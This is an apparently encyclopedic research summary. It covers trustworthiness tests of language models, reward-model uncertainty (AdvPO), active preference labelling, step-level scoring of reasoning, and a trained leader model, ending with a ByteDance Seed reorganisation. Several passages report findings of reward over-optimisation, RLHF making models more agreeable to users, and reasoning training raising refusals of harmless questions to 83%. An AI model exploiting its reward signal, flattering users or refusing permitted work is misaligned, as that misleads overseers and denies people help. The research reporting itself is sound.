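To test causal reasoning, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 300 pairs of events in the form "After A, B". For each pair, they asked the models whether A caused B, and whether changing B to reverse the sentence's sentiment would also require changing A to keep the sentence consistent. They meant this to test whether a model understands a necessary cause, one without which the effect would not have happened.

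The three most recent OpenAI models beat davinci by a wide margin on both questions, but even GPT-4 scored less than 70% on the second. Liu and colleagues saw this as a sign of inconsistency, since GPT-4 had written the pairs itself. For example, it had presented a neighbourhood clean-up and the sighting of an endangered animal as unrelated events, but later answered that the first caused the second. They acknowledged that some pairs might not have the causal relationship GPT-4 had assigned to them.

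The second question has a deeper problem, because it does not test for necessary causes. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning the lottery, but "After she bought a ticket, she lost" is consistent without any change to the first half. A change to B forces a change to A only when A is *sufficient* for B, so a model that reasoned correctly could lose marks. The prompt for writing the pairs is also confused. It asks for events where A is not a cause of B, where A is "a cause of Event B and a necessary cause", and where A is a necessary cause. The last two types overlap, and no type covers causes that aren't necessary. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-4 understood causes.

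### Turning the tests into training data

Liu and colleagues also showed that graded test answers can serve as training data. Answers that GPT-4 classified as harmful became negative examples, and the rest became positive ones. They first fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on positive answers to 433 prompts. They then trained a reward model on positive and negative answers to 443 prompts and used it for RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the results on 100 new prompts and discarded any comparison where its choice changed with the order of the answers.

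GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model to the original on 71 prompts and the original on 13. It preferred the RLHF model to the fine-tuned one on 38 prompts and the fine-tuned one on 32. The first difference is clear, but the second could easily have arisen by chance, so the experiment provides no good evidence that the reward model helped. Fine-tuning also improved LLaMA-7B, a larger model, and GPT-4 preferred 78% of its new outputs. But GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so these models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 favours.

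### Are more aligned models more trustworthy?

The survey's main empirical conclusion is that more aligned models generally perform better on trustworthiness, though the size of the improvement varies by category. The safety and hallucination results fit this pattern, but the copyright and propaganda results do not. Even in the categories that fit, a comparison of six models can't show that alignment caused the trend. GPT-4 was more heavily aligned than OPT-1.3B, but it was also newer and far more capable, and more capable models are better at following a test's format. GPT-4 also graded tests in which it was itself being evaluated. Liu and colleagues listed their reliance on a model to judge answers as a limitation and acknowledged that human reviewers would be more accurate.

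A better test compares the same model before and after alignment training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did this with four open models of up to 7 billion parameters, using about 100,000 examples of human preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. After training, the models missed about 40% of immoral actions on average, down from 57%. Toxicity hardly changed, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%.

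They suspected that the training had made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the stereotypes. It might also explain some of the moral improvement. Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so the right answer to "is this against human morality?" was always yes, while on the stereotype test yes was always the bad answer. A model that learned to say yes more often would therefore do better on the ethics test and worse on the stereotype test. General preference training did not make these models more trustworthy overall. GPT-4's better scores in the survey may owe more to OpenAI's specific work on safety, or to the model's ability, than to RLHF itself.

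Later work has also weakened the case for using refusal as a measure of trustworthiness. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after further training to reason step by step. When that training consisted of imitating written-out reasoning, refusals on harmless moral questions rose from 0.5% to 83%, and accuracy fell from 59% to 26%. A model like that could do very well on the survey's stereotype questions. Yet the same group of models leaked personal data in 83% of cases, up from 22%, even when the prompt included examples of refusing to do so, and their toxicity score more than doubled. Other kinds of reasoning training had different side effects. Kini and colleagues studied training for reasoning, not alignment, so their results don't directly contradict the survey, but they do show that a model can refuse often and still be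 untrustworthy.

### Later use

Other researchers have used the survey mainly for its categories. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review of ethical and robust language models, adopted all seven. It also reported repeating earlier tests and finding that GPT-4 and other prominent models now met more of the criteria. In February 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository featured the survey as the 30th framework in its collection of AI risk classifications. The repository's page, *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), lists the seven categories and their sub-categories and mentions the measurement studies, but not their results.

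## Research on reward models, reasoning and cooperating language models, 2024 to 2026

A reward model is trained on answers that people have compared. During RLHF, the language model's answers drift away from those, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. This drift is one cause of reward over-optimisation. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) estimated how uncertain each score was and trained the language model to rely less on the uncertain ones. Xiaoying Zhang and Ton contributed equally to the paper, which Ton's CV lists under a shorter title as a NeurIPS 2024 paper.

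### How far to trust a score

Earlier methods trained several reward models and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, which means keeping several large networks in memory. Zhang and colleagues needed only one. A reward model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numbers, the embedding e(x, y), and its last layer multiplies these by weights φ to produce the score. They argued that the embedding benefits from everything the network learned from ordinary text, while the weights depend entirely on the preference data, so the weights are the likeliest source of error. Their measure of uncertainty is

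U(x, y) = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum covers every answer in the preference data, λ keeps the matrix invertible, and b sets the level of caution. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, λ and b are both 1, and the data contain 99 answers at (1, 0) and three at (0, 1). Then M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, while one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of √(1/4) = 0.5 because the data contain few answers like it.

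A Gaussian process with the kernel k = eᵀe′ and noise variance λ has a predictive variance of λ·eᵀM⁻¹e, so U is its standard deviation multiplied by b/√λ. This is an inference from comparing the two formulas. Zhang and colleagues called the embedding a feature map for a kernel and tested Gaussian processes as an alternative, but they don't seem to have pointed out the equivalence. The expression eᵀM⁻¹e also has the same form as the leverage scores that Ton and his co-authors used in 2018 to choose random features.

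Zhang and colleagues proved that, assuming an infinitely wide network, the true reward differs from the estimate by at most U plus a constant, with high probability. Each answer is counted separately in M, although a comparison only shows how two answers differ. If both answers in every pair share some feature, the labels contain no information about its weight, but the feature still adds to M as if they did.

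### Training for the worst plausible weights

The training method, AdvPO, considers all weights φ that are plausible given the data, finds the set that makes the language model's answers look worst, and trains the model to do well even then. To keep this from becoming too pessimistic, it measures the answers against reference answers, such as the ones people preferred in the dataset. The worst case has an exact solution, so the language model maximises

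(estimated lead over the reference answers) − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β·(drift from the starting model)

Here g is the average embedding of the model's answers minus the average embedding of the reference answers. In the terms of Ton's thesis, g is a difference between two kernel mean embeddings, though this connection is also an inference.

Earlier methods penalised each answer for its own uncertainty. AdvPO penalises only the uncertainty of the average, which is milder because some errors cancel. For example, if M is the identity matrix, b = 1, and two answers differ from the reference by (1, 1) and (1, −1), each has an uncertainty of √2, or about 1.41. The average of the two differences is (1, 0), which has an uncertainty of 1.

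In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels after corrupting 30% of them, and removed the penalty for drift to provoke over-optimisation. With PPO, the standard tuning algorithm, the smaller model's score kept rising while the larger model's score began to fall. AdvPO largely prevented this. The uncertainty U rose as the two scores moved apart, and tracked the gap better than disagreement among three models with 3 billion parameters each.

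They then trained on real human preferences about dialogues with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the answers twice, with their order swapped, and three people voted whenever its two judgments conflicted or it rated the answers as tied. The remaining comparisons in the table were ties.

| AdvPO against | Dialogues, wins / losses | Summaries, wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
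| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Three reward models with a penalty per answer | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

Much of AdvPO's large lead over PPO on summaries came from its use of reference answers. When PPO had them too, the lead fell from 57 percentage points to 16. The comparison used only 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts, so AdvPO's lead over this stronger version of PPO is not convincing on either task alone, but leads on both are unlikely to be due to chance.

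The user also has to choose b. Zhang and colleagues tried four values and picked one based on how training went, so the "plausible" weights don't correspond to a stated level of confidence such as 95%.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Zhang and colleagues suggested that uncertainty could also help decide which data to collect. Ton took up this idea with Yunyi Shen of MIT and Hao Sun of Cambridge, who share first authorship of "Active Reward Modeling", which Ton's CV lists at ICML 2025. An earlier version, *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), examines which pairs of answers to send to human labellers when labels are expensive.

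They started from the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, in which the chance that people prefer the first answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. If d is the difference between the answers' embeddings, a batch of comparisons provides the following information about the last layer's weights:

I = Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A useful pair therefore needs answers that differ and an outcome that is hard to predict, but the outcome becomes easier to predict as the answers differ more. With a single feature of weight 1, a difference of 0.1 gives about 0.002 units of information because the answers are almost the same. A difference of 8 gives 0.02 because almost everyone would choose the same answer. The best difference is about 2.4, which gives 0.44, and the predicted share of people who prefer the better answer is then about 92%. So the common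 strategy of picking the pairs closest to 50–50 isn't ideal.

Shen and colleagues chose pairs to maximize the determinant of I, a classical rule called D-optimality that shrinks the overall region of uncertainty around the weights. Searching every possible batch would take too long, so they estimated how much each pair contributes and took the pairs with the highest estimates. In effect, their approximation ranks pairs by p(1 − p)·dᵀA⁻¹d, where A is the information in the whole pool of candidates. This is almost the same expression as U², applied to differences between answers. Because the method scores each pair separately, it could select several that are nearly identical.

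They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using answers from three open language models and two datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. They retrained the reward model after each batch of 125 to 1,000 labels. D-optimality and a variant that accounts for earlier labels gave the best and most stable results. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones, and retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

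It is harder to say how much labelling this saves, because Shen and colleagues presented their results as learning curves and gave no overall percentage. Their labels also came from existing reward models, and people may be less consistent. This matters most for their finding that comparing answers to *different* prompts usually helps. A reward model scores all answers on one scale, so it can easily compare a recipe with a legal explanation, but a person may find that comparison meaningless.

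Sun, Shen and Ton had already studied the Bradley–Terry model in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, which *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) cites as an ICLR 2025 paper. Shen and colleagues credit what seems to be an earlier version with proving that the model is theoretically sound for reward modeling and exploring comparisons across prompts. Later, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) presented another experimental design for choosing pairs, with what its authors believe is the first guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the specific problem.

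### Scoring the steps of an argument

Missing labels also make it hard to check what a model says. The survey's hallucination test needed a correct answer to every question. *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao, Ton and colleagues, 2024) addressed the case where no correct answers are available. Jiaheng Wei is the first of its six authors and Ton is the third.

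For mathematics problems, the final answer is often known but nobody has marked the steps as right or wrong. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) proposed a way to find the faulty step from the final answer alone. Ton and Taufiq contributed equally and tossed a coin for the order of their names. Ton's CV lists the paper under ICML 2025, while the *Selected Publications* list on his website has it under ICLR 2025. The CV is probably right, because the paper includes the standard impact statement that ICML asks for.

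The idea is that a correct step should make the right answer easier to predict. Let Y be the right answer and Xⱼ the reasoning up to step j. The information gain of step j is

E[log p(Y | Xⱼ)] − E[log p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁)]

To estimate it, Ton and colleagues fine-tuned a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the right answer from unfinished reasoning.

Suppose a model has to work out 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y, for x = 20,000 and y = 7. The right answer is 60,014. With invented probabilities, the gains might look like this:

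1. From the question alone, the supervisor gives 60,014 a probability of 2%.
2. After "3x = 60,000", the probability is 10%, a gain of log(0.10/0.02) = 1.61.
3. After "2y = 14", it is 30%, a gain of 1.10.
4. After the wrong sum "3x + 2y = 74,000", it is 27%, a gain of −0.11, so this is the suspicious step.

They ran this test on Llama-3-8B, an open model, with x and y of up to 100,000. They compared information gain with two existing methods, an outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd. The outcome reward model predicts from the reasoning so far whether the final answer will be right. Math-Shepherd has the model finish the problem several times from each step and counts how often it succeeds.

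| Step | Model's accuracy | Information gain | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 80% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.068 |
| 2y | 98% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.059 |
| 3x + 2y | 42% | 0.027 | 0.24 | 0.0007 |

Llama usually failed when one number was large and the other small. The outcome reward model could predict this from the question, so its prediction never changed and didn't show which step was wrong. Math-Shepherd's score was low from the start, and it wrongly flagged 86% of the correct steps.

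Information gain wrongly flagged only 2% of correct steps, but it missed about half of the wrong ones. The model made more mistakes on 3x than on 2y, yet 3x had the larger gain, so the size of the gain does not measure accuracy.

In another test, GPT-4 solved school mathematics problems with every multiplication deliberately wrong. Ton and colleagues selected problems in which subtraction appeared only alongside multiplication. Information gain was close to zero for multiplication (0.026) and about 1 for the other operations, while the outcome reward model wrongly flagged subtraction as well as multiplication. These tests were designed to expose the weakness of methods that judge steps by the model's final success, so the most realistic comparison is on PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions with each step marked by people. The advantage was smaller there, with information gain classifying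 74% of steps correctly and the outcome reward model 69%. Information gain caught more of the wrong steps (84% against 55%) but also flagged more of the right ones (37% against 18%).

The theory makes the strong assumption that a wrong step gives no information about the right answer. But if a model's sums are always one too high, a supervisor trained on its work can learn to subtract one, and the faulty step will still show a gain. A correct step may also show none, for example if it only checks earlier work or if the supervisor could already do the sum itself. The method also needs the right final answer, so it can diagnose a model on solved problems but can't check its reasoning on new ones.

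### One trained leader and three untrained models

Several language models often do better together than one alone, for instance by reading and criticising each other's answers in a debate. In ACC-Collab, which Ton lists as "ACC-Debate" at ICLR 2025, Andrew Estornell, Ton, Yao and Liu trained two models as a team, one to answer and one to criticise. Training several models takes a lot of compute, so in *How to Train a Leader* (2025), Estornell, Ton and colleagues trained only one. Estornell, Ton and Taufiq contributed equally to this second paper and chose their author order at random.

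Three untrained models first answer a question independently. The leader reads their answers, reasons about them and writes its own. The three then revise their answers using the leader's, and the leader answers again. In the main experiments this continued for five rounds. The leader was Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and the team consisted of Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and an untrained copy of Qwen2.5.

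The leader learned in two stages. It first imitated examples in which a model begins with faulty reasoning, notices the mistake and corrects it. It then practised on questions that came with the team's answers, writing several answers to each, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. If two of eight answers are right, for example, the average reward is 0.25, so the right answers count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. Estornell and colleagues left out questions on which at least 75% of the team's answers were right, since the leader might learn from these simply to trust the team.

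The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. This avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues faced, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. But it only works for questions whose answers can be checked.

The three benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and MATH (mathematics problems).

| Method | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
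|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen alone | 73.4% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen trained and tested alone | 74.2% | 79.1% | 71.2% |
| Debate among the three models | 77.1% | 78.5% | 65.3% |
| ACC-Collab | 76.1% | 80.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen leader without its team | 75.7% | 85.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen leader with its team | 78.2% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 leader with its team | 75.0% | 81.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1 leader with its team | 74.1% | 77.1% | 72.0% |

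With Qwen as leader, the method outperformed all the alternatives tested on all three benchmarks. Further training on answers from later rounds raised the scores to 79.2%, 92.0% and 77.1%. The leader's score without its team may be the most useful result. Training with other models' solutions seems to have made it better at solving problems alone, and running it alone takes no more compute than running any single model of its size.

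The results with other leaders were mixed. The Gemma-2 leader beat debate on BBH and MATH but lost on MMLU, and the Llama-3.1 leader lost on both MMLU and BBH. Estornell and colleagues suggested that a good leader needs strong reasoning to begin with. These two leaders also seem to have skipped the first stage of training, which may explain part of the difference. Without that stage, the Qwen leader also lost to debate on MMLU, scoring 75.9%.

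Replacing the varied team with three copies of Qwen lowered the leader's accuracy to 74.2% on MMLU and 81.6% on BBH, but made no real difference on MATH. The full method is slow because five rounds require 20 answers per question and the leader has to wait for the team in each round. To check whether the extra computation explained the gains, Estornell and colleagues allowed every method 40 answers and took a majority vote. The Qwen leader still came first, with only two rounds per run.

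### ByteDance Seed and the 2026 reorganisation

Ton listed his affiliation as ByteDance Research on the active labelling paper in February 2025 and as ByteDance Seed on *How to Train a Leader* in July. His CV lists the two as one continuous job, so the change was probably a company reorganisation rather than a new position.

By January 2026, Ton had written on his website that his focus was "evolutionary search, active knowledge acquisition, and open-ended behaviour in LLM agents". Evolutionary search usually means generating many candidate solutions, keeping the best and varying them. Active knowledge acquisition seems to mean that an agent decides what it needs to find out, which sounds close to his work on labelling.

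Seed's Responsible AI team had broad interests by then. The selected papers on its *Responsible AI* page, which was still up in June 2026, covered how agents remember what they see, how language models store knowledge, and an agent that searches for academic papers.

In October, Seed decided to move the team into its new Alignment & Preparedness department. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), citing an internal email reported by the Chinese newspaper The Paper, said that members of the Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team would transfer. Yan Lin would lead the department and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Its work would include specifying how models should behave, testing their safety, training them to stay within authorised limits and monitoring risks. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle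 Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cited The Paper as saying that no other frontier AI lab in China had such a department. AsiaOne reported that Seed promised the department computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams.

It is not clear whether Ton moved with the team, as the reports name only the department's leaders. He probably did if his CV, which lists him under Responsible AI, is up to date, but the advertised posts were in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, not London.
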